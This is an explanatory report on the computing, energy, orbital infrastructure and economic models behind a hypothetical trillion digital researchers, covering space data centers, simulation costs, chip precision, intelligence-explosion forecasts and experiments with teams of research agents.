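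The largest plan is SpaceX's Starmind. On November 25, 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission authorized up to a million Starmind satellites, compared with the roughly 17,000 satellites operating today. SpaceX has to launch at least one by November 2033, a tenth of them by 2035 and half by 2038, according to KSL's *US authorizes SpaceX to deploy 1 million satellites for AI data centers*. The rest are due by November 2040, and the license covers radio communications but leaves other technical and regulatory questions open, according to TechRadar's *FCC clears SpaceX's 1-million-satellite Starmind constellation*.

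*The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026) lists other plans, including Blue Origin's plan for 51,600 satellites and one by Adaspace in China. SpaceX hopes to launch the first Starmind satellites in the third quarter of 2027, according to *Green light for Starmind* (Wall, 2026).

If each satellite had 100 kilowatts of power, like SpaceX's next Starlink satellites, a million of them would supply 100 gigawatts. That would be enough for 150 million H100-equivalents at today's efficiency, which is more than seven times the number sold by the end of 2025 but only 0.015% of a trillion.

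Only small prototypes have reached orbit so far. The startup Starcloud launched an H100 in 2025. Google launched a satellite with four of its TPUs on October 1, 2026, and later that month had an AI model on board write a haiku. The Vanguard USA's *Google's Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 on a TPU in orbit* (2026) reports that the satellite generates up to one kilowatt and can run only one TPU at a time, for about 20 minutes at a stretch. Information Age's *Pings in space* says the satellite has to pause every 15 minutes to shed heat. Google plans to launch two linked satellites in 2027.

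Radiation may be less of an obstacle to computing in orbit than it sounds. Google's researchers fired protons at a TPU and found no permanent failures at 20 times the dose expected over five years in orbit, though its memory began to malfunction at almost three times the expected dose. They estimated that radiation would corrupt about one answer in 3 million, which is probably tolerable for running a model but might not be for training one. Van Berkel also thinks running models in orbit may be feasible, but considers laser links between satellites too slow for training the largest ones competitively. Digital minds mostly need computing to run models, which suits orbit better than training does.

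### Radiators and rockets

A satellite has no air or water to carry heat away, so it must radiate its heat into space. The heat a surface radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature. Raising a radiator's temperature from 350 to 385 kelvin reduces the area needed by almost a third, but the chips must then tolerate the higher temperature. Turyshev estimates that one megawatt of computing needs 2,500 square meters of radiators and 5,640 square meters of solar panels. Van Berkel's estimate works out to about 940 square meters of radiating surface per megawatt, but he assumes a perfect radiator at 370 kelvin and ignores the heat it absorbs from its surroundings.

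*Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes spreading the chips across the solar panels, so that each panel also serves as the radiator. The design is still only a concept, but the physics is favorable. A flat panel facing the sun settles at around 331 kelvin (58°C) if it absorbs all the light and radiates from both sides. Running chips on the panel hardly changes its temperature, because their electricity comes from sunlight the panel absorbs anyway.

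Mass determines most of the cost. Turyshev puts a satellite's total mass at 34 to 59 kilograms per kilowatt. Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, has talked of 100 kilowatts per ton, or about 10 kilograms per kilowatt. Turyshev calculates that at 40 kilograms per kilowatt, building and launching a satellite could cost no more than $250 to $1,000 per kilogram to compete with a data center's infrastructure on the ground. Launch alone on SpaceX's Falcon 9 costs 3.4 to 13.5 times that limit.

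Launches should get cheaper. Google's researchers found that SpaceX's price per kilogram has fallen about 20% with each doubling of the total mass launched. If that continues, and SpaceX's Starship rocket flies about 180 times a year, the price could drop to $200 per kilogram by around 2035. Spread over a satellite's life, launch would then cost at least $810 a year for each kilowatt, not counting the cost of building the satellite. Power for a data center in the United States costs $570 to $3,000 a year for each kilowatt.

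If a trillion minds ran in orbit at the limit for conventional chips, they would need 34 million satellites of 100 kilowatts each. At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, the satellites would weigh about 136 million tonnes. If each lasted five years, operators would have to replace 27 million tonnes a year, which would take about 370 Starship flights a day, each carrying 200 tonnes. At $200 per kilogram, launches would cost about $5.4 trillion a year, while the same electricity on the ground would cost $3 trillion. With Musk's lighter satellites, launches would cost only about $1.4 trillion a year, so whether orbit saves money depends heavily on how light the satellites are.

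The satellites would also have to come down. Van Berkel cites a simulation in which 10,000 tonnes of satellites burn up in the atmosphere each year. The resulting aluminum oxide changed temperatures in the upper atmosphere by 1.5°C and affected the ozone hole. A trillion minds in orbit would mean up to 2,700 times as much debris. Satellites could also collide, and astronomers object to their brightness, radio noise and heat. SpaceX has promised to test satellites at low altitudes before raising them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026). The company also warned investors in a filing that orbital data centers might never be commercially viable.

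Satellites become more practical as computers become more efficient, but efficient computers also make it easier to stay on the ground. At the conventional limit, ground-based solar panels covering about 100,000 square kilometers, roughly the area of Iceland, could power a trillion minds. At today's efficiency, finding enough land would be much harder, but the satellites would weigh about 27 billion tonnes, equal to 14 years of world steel production.

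## How much computing would their scientific simulations need?

A trillion digital researchers would need computers to run scientific simulations as well as their own minds. Chemists know the equations that govern how a drug binds to a protein, but nobody can solve them by thought alone, so a chemist has to make the drug and test it or have a computer work through the equations numerically. A digital chemist would have the same choice, and the chips running its simulation couldn't run another chemist at the same time.

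A simulation divides its subject into pieces, such as atoms or small boxes of air, and calculates how each piece changes over one short step of time. It then repeats this for the next step:

> cost = number of pieces × operations per piece per step × number of steps

### Air and water

Suppose an engineer simulates the air around a wing by dividing it into cubes 1 millimeter wide. Halving the width turns each cube into eight. The time step also has to halve, because the calculation becomes unstable if a pressure wave can cross more than about one cube per step. The finer simulation therefore needs 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 times as much computing. Making the cubes ten times narrower requires 10,000 times as much.

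Climate modelers usually keep the number of vertical layers fixed, so halving the horizontal grid spacing takes only 8 times as much computing. In *Computing the Full Earth System at 1 km Resolution* (2025), Klocke, Frauen and colleagues reduced the spacing from 10 kilometers to 1.25. This required 64 times as many grid cells and shortened the atmosphere's time step from 75 seconds to 10, which together meant about 480 times as much computing. At the finer spacing, thunderstorms arise from the model's physics, while coarser models have to estimate the storms' average effect with statistical rules.

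### Molecules and materials

Atoms vibrate so fast that each step in a molecular simulation can cover only about 2 femtoseconds (a femtosecond is 10^−15 seconds). Simulating a microsecond takes 500 million steps. How the cost grows with the size of the molecule depends on how the program treats the electrons, which form the chemical bonds:

| Method | Cost of doubling the molecule's size |
|---|---|
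| Fixed forces between atoms, with no electrons | 2 times |
| Density functional theory, which tracks the average density of electrons | About 8 times |
| MP2, which also corrects for how electrons avoid each other | About 32 times |
| Exact solution | The cost is squared |

The exact solution takes so much computing because each orbital, a place that electrons can occupy, can be empty, hold one electron of either spin, or hold two. Ten orbitals allow about a million arrangements, and twenty allow about a trillion. Chemists rarely attempt the exact solution, but their approximations have improved greatly. According to ACM's *Using the World's Fastest Exascale Computer* (2024), the team that won that year's Gordon Bell Prize for supercomputing used an approximation called MP2 to simulate more than a million electrons.

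The 2026 Gordon Bell Prize went to a simulation of the FeMo-cofactor, a cluster of iron, molybdenum and other atoms that helps bacteria turn nitrogen into ammonia. Researchers had often cited simulating it as an example of a problem for future quantum computers. The winning team ran its code at 1.5×10^18 FLOP/s on China's LineShine supercomputer, according to The Vanguard USA's *Chinese Team Wins 2026 ACM Gordon Bell Prize* (2026). Months earlier, *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy* (2026) estimated the energy of a standard model of the cluster accurately enough to be useful in chemistry, though it relied on extrapolation. It also found that simpler methods may be good enough, so similar problems might not need a supercomputer.

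### Whole cells

A typical bacterium is about a cubic micrometer and contains roughly 10^11 atoms. Simulating every atom in it for an hour would take 1.8×10^18 steps. At 10,000 operations per atom per step, that comes to about 2×10^33 FLOP, or 57 million years on a machine that does 10^18 FLOP/s.

The trillion H100s that could run a trillion minds could, in theory, do this arithmetic in three weeks. But each step depends on the one before, so the chips would have to finish a step every picosecond (10^−12 seconds), and light travels only a third of a millimeter in that time. At a more realistic million steps per second, the simulated hour would take 57,000 years, however many chips worked on it.

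Biologists therefore use much coarser models, which count the molecules of each kind and apply a rate to each reaction. These models can run on ordinary computers, but someone has to measure the rates, so they are limited by data rather than computing, as brain emulation is.

### The largest scientific machines

Scientists usually want 64-bit arithmetic, in which each number has about 16 significant digits. An exascale computer can do at least 10^18 of these operations per second. There are five on the public rankings, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* gives the power they use:

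| Machine | Country | 64-bit FLOP/s on the ranking test | FLOP/s on a data-heavy test | Power, in megawatts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | China | 2.20×10^18 | 2.2×10^16 | 42.2 |
| El Capitan | United States | 1.81×10^18 | 1.7×10^16 | 29.7 |
| Frontier | United States | 1.35×10^18 | 1.4×10^16 | 24.6 |
| Aurora | United States | 1.01×10^18 | 0.6×10^16 | 38.7 |
| JUPITER Booster | Germany | 1.00×10^18 | No result submitted | 15.8 |

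The ranking test solves a huge set of linear equations, which keeps the arithmetic units busy. The data-heavy test is more like many real simulations, and the machines run it at 1% of their ranked speed or less. As with AI agents, the processors spend much of their time waiting for data from memory.

Klocke and colleagues' climate model has this problem too. It divides the atmosphere and ocean into about 50 billion cells, and storing its full state takes 8 terabytes. It simulated 145.7 days of weather, ocean currents and carbon flows per day of computing on 20,480 of JUPITER's chips. insideHPC's *At SC25, 26-Member Team Wins ACM Gordon Bell Prize* (2025) reported that the team won the 2025 Gordon Bell Prize for Climate Modelling.

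That speed was measured in runs that each covered only three simulated hours and took about 74 seconds to compute. At the same speed, a century would take about 250 days. The chips can draw up to 14 megawatts together, so the electricity would cost around $8 million at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Cutting the grid spacing by another factor of ten, to 125 meters, would slow the model a thousandfold, so simulating one day would take a week.

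Adding more chips speeds up a simulation less and less. With ten times as many chips, the model ran only 4.5 times as fast, because each chip had fewer cells to work on and spent more of its time exchanging data. A large stock of chips is therefore better for running many simulations at once than for finishing one quickly, which would frustrate a researcher who thinks at ten times human speed.

Better mathematics can save far more computing time than better hardware. In *Real-time Bayesian inference at extreme scale*, Henneking, Camier and colleagues (2025) wanted to work out from pressure sensors how an earthquake had moved the seafloor, quickly enough to warn people about a tsunami. The standard method would have taken 50 years on 512 GPUs. In their model, the ocean responds to a given movement in the same way whenever it happens, so they could run one simulation for each of 600 sensors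 and 21 forecast locations beforehand and reuse the results. After an earthquake, the remaining calculation takes 0.2 seconds.

The reported ten-billion-fold speed-up leaves out the preparation. At about an hour each on the same 512 GPUs, the 621 simulations would take about 26 days. That is still 700 times shorter than 50 years, and the simulations only have to be run once. In a separate test, the simulation code ran on 43,520 of El Capitan's GPUs and handled 55.5 trillion unknowns.

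### Why AI chips' speeds aren't comparable

AI models work well with 16-bit, 8-bit or even 4-bit numbers, but many simulations don't. In the usual 16-bit format, the possible values near 288 (a typical air temperature in kelvin) are 0.25 apart. If the air warms by 0.001 degrees in a 10-second step, the computer rounds the change to zero, and the simulated air never warms up. Even 32-bit arithmetic was unstable for the tsunami problem.

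Nvidia's chips have become much faster at low precision and slower at 64-bit. Dongarra, Reed and Gannon, in *Ride the Wave, Build the Future*, list these peak speeds, in trillions of operations per second:

| | Hopper (H200) | Blackwell (B200) | Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 67 | 40 | 33 |
| 16-bit | 989 | 2,250 | 4,000 |
| 16-bit speed as a multiple of 64-bit | 15 | 56 | 121 |
| Memory bandwidth, in terabytes per second | 4.8 | 8 | 22 |

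A machine's headline speed can therefore be misleading. Lux, a new supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, can do 4×10^19 operations per second at 4-bit precision but only 3.2×10^17 at 64-bit, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*. The 4-bit figure is 22 times El Capitan's 64-bit speed of 1.8×10^18, but on the same 64-bit test Lux is about an eighth as fast as El Capitan.

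Mixed precision closes some of the gap. The computer finds a rough answer in low precision, measures the error in high precision, and solves for a correction. El Capitan runs 9.2 times as fast this way on a version of the ranking test, and the FeMo-cofactor team's code ran almost four times as fast. A simulation that spends most of its time waiting for memory speeds up only as much as the lower-precision numbers reduce the data it moves.

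### A day a year for each researcher

Suppose each of a trillion digital researchers gets one day a year on a machine that does 10^18 FLOP/s. On an average day, about 2.7 billion of them would be using one:

> 10^12 researchers × 10^18 FLOP/s ÷ 365 ≈ 2.7×10^27 FLOP/s

The simulations would need nearly three times as many FLOP/s as the minds, which would use 10^27 in total at 10^15 each. The difference in chips would be far larger, because the simulations use 64-bit operations, which take more hardware than the minds' 16-bit ones. JUPITER uses about 24,000 chips of the H100's generation to reach 10^18 64-bit FLOP/s. At that rate, the simulations would take 65 trillion chips, compared with one trillion for the minds.

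They would also draw about 43,000 terawatts, a quarter of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Even at the limit for conventional chips, they would need around 150 terawatts, if energy per operation rises with the square of the number of bits. That is more than seven times humanity's current energy use.

But a day a year on an exascale machine is about 1,700 times what each of the world's 12 million human researchers would get from an equal share of today's 500 highest-ranked supercomputers. Those supercomputers have a combined speed of 1.96×10^19 FLOP/s, according to Tom's Hardware, or about 1.6×10^12 FLOP/s per researcher. The ranking leaves out many smaller university machines and cloud services, so the true difference is somewhat smaller.

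| Simulation for each researcher | 64-bit FLOP/s for a trillion researchers | H100-generation chips | Power at JUPITER's efficiency, in terawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's average, from the 500 ranked machines | 1.6×10^24 | 38 billion | 26 |
| One hour a year at 10^18 FLOP/s | 1.1×10^26 | 2.7 trillion | 1,800 |
| One day a year at 10^18 FLOP/s | 2.7×10^27 | 65 trillion | 43,000 |

If each researcher used today's average amount of simulation time, simulations would add only about 4% to the trillion chips that the minds need. If each used a day a year, more than 98% of all the chips would be running simulations. If only a tenth of the world's computing capacity ran minds, as in one of the earlier growth calculations, the rest would give each researcher about three hours a year.

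Researchers can also share results. Thousands of them could use the output of a single climate run, and many of a trillion researchers' questions would probably be related. If every 100 researchers shared one day of simulation time a year, their simulations would need about 650 billion chips, which is fewer than their minds would need.

If every mind used a day of simulation time a year, computing would have to grow about 22% a year through 2100, rather than 16%. In the scenario where efficiency improves 10% a year after 2030, the number of minds would reach a trillion around 2105 instead of 2072. These estimates assume that chips improve as quickly at 64-bit arithmetic as at 16-bit, which Nvidia's recent chips have not done.

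### Learned approximations

A neural network can often learn to predict a simulation's result without computing every step. In weather forecasting, these networks learn from about 40 years of atmospheric records. They can produce a 10-day forecast in seconds instead of hours, with accuracy close to that of Europe's main forecasting center, according to Dongarra and colleagues. Cutting an hour to a few seconds is roughly a thousandfold speed-up, though neural networks and conventional simulations usually run on different hardware.

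The shortcut can be even greater for proteins. Simulating a protein that takes a millisecond to fold would take 500 billion steps. AlphaFold and RoseTTAFold skip the folding and predict the final shape from the protein's sequence. Dongarra and colleagues write that many scientists now consider this prediction problem solved. But a predicted shape doesn't show everything a simulation would, such as how the protein moves.

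For materials, a neural network can learn the forces between atoms from quantum calculations on small samples. The computing needed to run it then grows roughly in proportion to the number of atoms. Simulating 1,000 times as many atoms takes about 1,000 times as much computing with the network, compared with about a billion times as much with density functional theory.

These approximations tend to fail outside their training data. For example, weather models trained on historical records can't predict when a tornado will form, but detailed simulations of the air now can. The same weakness could affect forecasts for a climate much warmer than any in those records. This is a particular problem for researchers, who often look for materials or molecules unlike any studied before.

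Some problems don't suit learned approximations. Henneking and colleagues considered training a neural network for their tsunami forecasts, but each training example would have taken about an hour on 512 GPUs, and the network would have had to handle a billion inputs. Networks can handle that many inputs when a few patterns explain most of the results, but the seafloor problem had almost as many independent patterns as measurements.

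Dongarra and colleagues recommend using both methods. Researchers run a simulation enough times to train a network, use the network to search through many possibilities, and then check the best ones with the full simulation. Suppose a team wants to test a million alloys. If it simulates 10,000 to train the network and another 1,000 to check the most promising, it needs 11,000 simulations instead of a million, or about 90 times fewer. If every researcher gets a day of simulation a year, the same reduction would cut the number of chips needed from 65 trillion to about 700 billion. The reduction would be smaller if the network misjudged the best alloys, because the team would have to check more candidates.

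### Whose needs shape the hardware

Dongarra and colleagues argue that scientific computing has lost its influence over chip design. Scientists used to buy the largest machines, so manufacturers listened to them. Now the biggest customers are AI companies and cloud providers, which want fast low-precision arithmetic. Some design their own chips and keep the newest ones for themselves or a few partners. Scientists therefore have to adapt their programs to hardware designed for these customers.

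Recent supercomputer rankings support this. TOP500 (2026) reported that only 27 machines on its November 2026 list were new, the fewest ever, and that the combined speed of all 500 had grown just 4.4% in six months. According to ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026), TOP500 thinks growth has moved to AI data centers, whose demand has made memory and other parts harder for everyone else to get. The two largest AI sites together have 2.1 million H100-equivalents, about 90 times the number of chips in JUPITER.

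AI hardware can still help some scientific simulations. Rubin has more than four times the memory bandwidth of the H200, so a climate model limited mainly by memory bandwidth could run much faster on it despite the slower 64-bit arithmetic. Governments can also fund their own designs. LineShine, the fastest machine on the list, uses Chinese processors and no separate AI chips.

Dongarra and colleagues want scientists to use AI hardware where it works and governments to fund alternatives for other work. They would judge machines by the energy used per answer that passes an accuracy test, and they propose a national program to cut this about 100-fold. This would require both better algorithms and chips that move less data. They suggest building many small, efficient machines instead of a giant one, since much scientific work consists of separate jobs that can run in parallel. A large population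 of digital researchers would probably produce many such jobs.

The US government has started to combine AI agents with supercomputers, laboratories and scientific data through its Genesis Mission, which President Trump established by executive order in November 2025. The order calls for agents that test hypotheses and automate research. The goal is to double the productivity of American research within a decade, which requires growth of about 7% a year, according to *2026 Futurist Awards Spotlight DOE's Genesis Mission* (2026). The program has 300 teams working on its 33 challenge projects.

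Lux is the mission's first dedicated supercomputer. It runs simulations, trains AI models and hosts agents, and about half of its 3.5 million node-hours a year go to the mission, according to The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* (2026). Each node has about eight chips, so the mission's half equals about 1,600 chips running nonstop. At one to five frontier agents per chip, the earlier estimate for Nvidia's GB300, those chips could run 1,600 to 8,000 agents, but only if they ran no simulations.

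## Would a trillion digital researchers speed up science in proportion?

A trillion digital researchers would almost certainly not speed up science in proportion to their number. They would outnumber today's 12 million human researchers by about 80,000 to one, but many would repeat each other's work, some would have to wait for experiments to finish, and discoveries would get harder as the easy ones ran out. The size of the speed-up is very uncertain. In published models, 100,000 times as many researchers could make progress anywhere from twice to thousands of times as fast.

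### The research equation

Economists often describe research-driven growth with an equation like this:

> growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

S is the number of researchers and α is a constant. A is the level of technology, which economists measure by how much the economy can produce with a given amount of labor and equipment.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. In practice λ is probably lower, because two teams sometimes make the same discovery and the second team adds little. With 100,000 times as many researchers, progress speeds up 316-fold if λ is 0.5 (100,000^0.5 ≈ 316), but only 10-fold if λ is 0.2.

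The exponent β (beta) accounts for ideas getting harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors measured this effect in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they estimated that the effective number of researchers has grown roughly 20-fold since 1930, while technology has kept advancing at about the same rate. The average researcher therefore contributes about a twentieth as much to growth as in 1930. If λ is 0.75, their estimate of β is 2.4. With these values, each time the level of technology doubles, it takes about nine times as many researchers to keep it growing at the same rate.

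There is less evidence on λ, because a fall in output per researcher could come from either duplication or harder problems. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, uses 0.75 and cites earlier evidence that λ is above 0.5. It also cites a 2024 analysis by Ekerdt and Wu, who attribute about half of the apparent duplication to a fall in researchers' average ability as the profession grew. Copies of an AI model don't get less able as their number grows, so λ could be closer to 1 for digital researchers.

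The next table shows what would happen if the number of researchers rose 100,000-fold overnight and then stayed constant. Each row uses a β that fits the same history, in which 4% more researchers each year produced 1.25% annual progress. An "ordinary year" is 1.25% of progress.

| λ | Initial speed-up | Ordinary years of progress in the first year | Ordinary years of progress in the first ten years |
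|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 5,600-fold | 171 | 248 |
| 0.5 | 316-fold | 100 | 208 |
| 0.2 | 10-fold | 10 | 73 |

In the top row, the researchers make 171 years' worth of progress in the first year but only 77 years' worth in the next nine. They could keep up the pace only if their number kept growing. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about AI companies. In the standard model, a fixed population of automated researchers can't sustain exponential growth, so a company needs more efficient algorithms to run more researchers on its chips.

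The table also assumes that λ stays the same from 12 million researchers to a trillion. The 20-fold increase since 1930 is too small to be much help in judging that assumption. MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider an equation, suggested by the economist Phil Trammell, in which progress depends on the logarithm of the number of researchers. For a small increase from today's number, it gives the same result as a λ of 0.75, but for a 100,000-fold increase, it gives an initial speed-up of about 10-fold instead of 5,600-fold.

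### Why some people expect an explosion

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect research effort to grow fast enough to overcome both kinds of diminishing returns. If trends continued until AI did as much research as all humans combined, they estimate its effort would then grow about 25-fold a year, because the computing needed to run a model of a given ability falls about 10-fold a year while the computing available to run models grows 2.5-fold. At that rate, the equivalent of 12 million researchers would become a trillion in about three and a half years.

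They calculate that a century of progress in ten years would need about 600 times as much research effort by the end of the decade. Effort has to rise about 22-fold at the start to make progress ten times as fast, then grow 40% a year to maintain that pace as ideas get harder to find. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year, or 10-million-fold in a decade, but this produces only a little over 300 years' worth of progress.

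MacAskill and Moorhouse say that AI research effort is growing 600 times as fast as human research effort, but the two rates measure different things. The AI rate, 25-fold a year, includes better software and more computing, while the human rate, 4% a year, is mostly a head count. Human researchers also get faster computers and better instruments every year. If these made each researcher 10% more productive annually, human effort would grow about 14% a year. The parts of the AI rate also depend on each other, because companies will probably buy fewer chips if algorithms stop improving.

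The criticism weakens the comparison more than the conclusion, because a century of progress in a decade requires research effort to grow only about 100% a year, far below 25-fold. Defenders of the forecast can also point out that the trends in AI have already held over many orders of magnitude. A more serious weakness is that the figure for the tenfold annual fall in cost is based partly on the price of reaching a given score on a multiple-choice exam, which isn't much like research.

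AI research might also increase the number of researchers by itself. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a loop in which better AI expands the workforce doing AI research, and the larger workforce then produces better AI.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) illustrates the loop with a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After enough papers, the software becomes twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. Further doublings in efficiency allow four, then eight.

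| | Papers needed for the first three doublings | Months each doubling takes |
|---|---|---|
| Progress fizzles out | 2, then 6, then 18 | 2, then 3, then 4.5 |
| Progress explodes | 2, then 3, then 4.5 | 2, then 1.5, then 1.1 |

Ideas get harder to find in both rows. Each doubling still takes less time than the one before if it needs less than twice as many papers, because the number of researchers has doubled in the meantime. If every doubling followed the pattern in the second row, the number of researchers would become infinite after eight months, but physical limits would stop the growth before then.

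To see which row is more realistic, Eth and Davidson look at how many times software's efficiency has doubled for each doubling of the total research done on it. A figure above 1 means an explosion. Epoch AI's central estimate for image recognition is 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its other estimates include 0.8 for computer chess and 1.6 for the amount of data that game-playing programs need. Most of these figures are above 1, but they cover narrow problems, and effort was measured only roughly, by the number of human researchers.

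Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, extend the loop to the whole economy. Progress in one field of research helps others, and a richer economy can pay for more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and just 5% of research elsewhere makes growth infinite within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if tasks are automated fast enough.

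### The parallelization limit

Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that adding researchers can't make progress arbitrarily fast. The standard research equation has no such limit. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers double the speed of progress, and another fourfold increase doubles it again.

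He gives the example of trying to make a robot factory more productive. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many ideas at once, but someone would have to build the simulator first.

Trammell therefore adds a parallelization limit, the point beyond which adding researchers at the same moment no longer speeds up progress:

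> effective researchers = the smaller of (the number of researchers, the number who can usefully work at once)

Suppose existing tools for dividing and combining work could keep a billion digital researchers usefully busy. If there were a trillion, the other 999 billion would add nothing until someone improved the tools. Improving them is also a research problem, so only a limited number of researchers could usefully work on it at once.

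He considers three cases for what happens once AI can do all AI research:

| How fast the parallelization limit rises | Result |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as the number of effective researchers | The same as in the standard model, including any explosion |
| Faster than technology advances, but slower than the number of researchers grows | An explosion, but a slower one |
| Only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth | Growth may be faster, but it doesn't keep accelerating |

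Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held back technology more than the parallelization limit has. This could change if the number of researchers suddenly grew much faster. He doesn't say which case is most likely, because hardly anyone has tried to measure how quickly the limit rises.

AI teams may be easier to coordinate than human ones. A new instance can start with the same knowledge as existing ones, without years of education, and instances can share code and experimental records directly. They presumably won't leave to start rival companies. At present, though, copies of one model tend to share the same biases, and this lack of variety could slow research. In Trammell's example, quantum mechanics might have progressed faster with one Einstein and one Bohr than with a hundred Einsteins. Developers might eventually make AI teams more intellectually varied than human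 ones.

Easier coordination could greatly raise the parallelization limit, but perhaps only once, and a population that kept growing would still reach the new limit. Smarter researchers, however, could speed up progress even if the limit stayed the same.

### Experiments with teams of agents

Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem and measuring how much progress they make in a fixed time. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*. They assigned each task to as many as 100 agents, with 12 hours per agent. The 12 tasks included speeding up programs for AI chips and writing a mathematical proof in a form that a computer can check. A program scored every attempt, and only the best one counted.

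When the agents worked separately, 50 of them achieved 81% to 100% of the improvement that 100 achieved. Wang and colleagues also tried putting all the agents in one team with a shared forum on four tasks, and on all four a team of 100 did worse than a team of 64. Ten separate teams of ten usually worked best. They beat 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks and scored 27% higher on average.

Wang and colleagues use this approximate formula to explain why separate attempts bring diminishing returns:

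> expected best score ≈ average score + spread × √(2 × ln N)

If N agents tried the same problem separately, their best score would beat the average by about √(2 ln N) standard deviations. That is about 3.0 for 100 agents and 7.4 for a trillion, only about 2.4 times as much. The formula assumes that scores follow a bell curve, which may not hold for such extreme results, but it suggests that a trillion separate attempts at one problem would be mostly wasted.

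Agents that work together can also waste effort. In the teams studied in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), more than one agent worked on 41% to 50% of the subtasks, and the teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent to reach the same performance.

*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that performance often rises at first as agents join a team, then falls as they repeat and contradict each other. Token use grows with the square of the number of agents, so one team of 100 would use ten times as many tokens as ten teams of ten. On some tasks, adding agents lowers performance from the start. Accuracy in abstract algebra and formal logic fell by as much as 27% when a team grew from one agent to eight, though this was with Llama 3.1, an older model.

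*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) found that the benefit of extra agents varies by task. Four agents working in parallel did 21% better than one on a programming-contest problem, but no better at improving the training of a small language model. The agents' progress leveled off even when they could communicate. Dropping their old sessions and starting afresh helped, and on one task a team that did this finished 15% ahead of agents working separately.

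Better organization can raise the limit. In *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026), a team of nine agents criticized each other's proposals before running them and kept a shared list of failed ideas. When working on the training of a small language model, the team needed 34 experiments to reach a result that took a single agent 65. The team then found seven further improvements from a starting point where the single agent found none. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), agents with specialized roles and shared experience wrote chip programs with 2% to 28% lower latency than those written by agents exploring independently.

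*AIRA_2* (2026) fits a smooth curve to the performance of research agents, with diminishing returns to both the number of agents and the time they have. But the formula assumes a ceiling of 100%, so the good fit is only weak evidence about what much larger numbers of agents would achieve.

All these experiments put more agents on a single task. A trillion researchers could instead split into teams of 100 and work on ten billion problems, where they would get in each other's way much less. But there may not be ten billion problems worth solving at any one time, and many would depend on the answers to others.

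### Longer projects

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems are an increasingly important part of research at the leading AI companies. Results are more mixed when agents run a project themselves. *ResearchGym* (2026) tested agents on real AI research problems and found that their performance typically stopped improving after about nine hours. After that, they spent more of their effort on retries, debugging and repeats of similar experiments. Buntz (2026) reported in *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* that agents also failed a less clearly defined assignment.

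*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes a more encouraging example, in which an agent worked on neural-network designs for several weeks with only occasional human intervention. But the agent tended to stay too close to ideas that had already worked, and it avoided risks after a failure. If a trillion copies of one model shared these tendencies, many would probably explore the same ideas.

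People could also hold back a large digital workforce. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) models projects in which agents make people faster, but people still have to make the decisions that are new to each project. In this model, doubling a project's size roughly doubles the human effort it takes, however capable the agents are. If each of a trillion digital researchers needed one minute of human attention a year, supervising them would be a full-time job for about 8 million people. A workforce that large makes sense only if AI can make almost all of the new decisions too.

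### Waiting for computers

In the project that lasted several weeks, the agent spent about 90% of the time training models or waiting in a queue for chips. If it had thought infinitely fast, it would have finished only about 10% sooner. More chips would shorten the queue, but some of the training would still take time.

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson examines this problem with a standard economic formula:

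> speed of progress = [0.5 × computing^ρ + 0.5 × research labor^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Computing and research labor are both scaled to equal 1 today. The parameter ρ (rho) describes how easily one can replace the other. If ρ is below zero, they are poor substitutes, and more research labor alone can't speed up progress beyond 0.5^(1/ρ) times today's rate.

| ρ | Speed-up from 100,000 times as much research labor | Speed-up from unlimited research labor |
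|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2-fold | 2-fold |
| −0.4 | 5.5-fold | 6-fold |
| −0.2 | 20-fold | 32-fold |
| −0.1 | 66-fold | 1,000-fold |
| 0 | 316-fold | No limit |

Economists' estimates of ρ for other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15. A study of US manufacturing implies −0.4. With that value, even an unlimited number of researchers would make AI software improve only about six times as fast.

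Davidson doubts that these estimates apply to AI research. They come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varied by about a factor of two, whereas automated research could change it by many orders of magnitude. Over longer periods, ρ tends to be closer to zero, perhaps because companies reorganize to make better use of whatever they have most of. AI researchers who think fast could reorganize in days or weeks.

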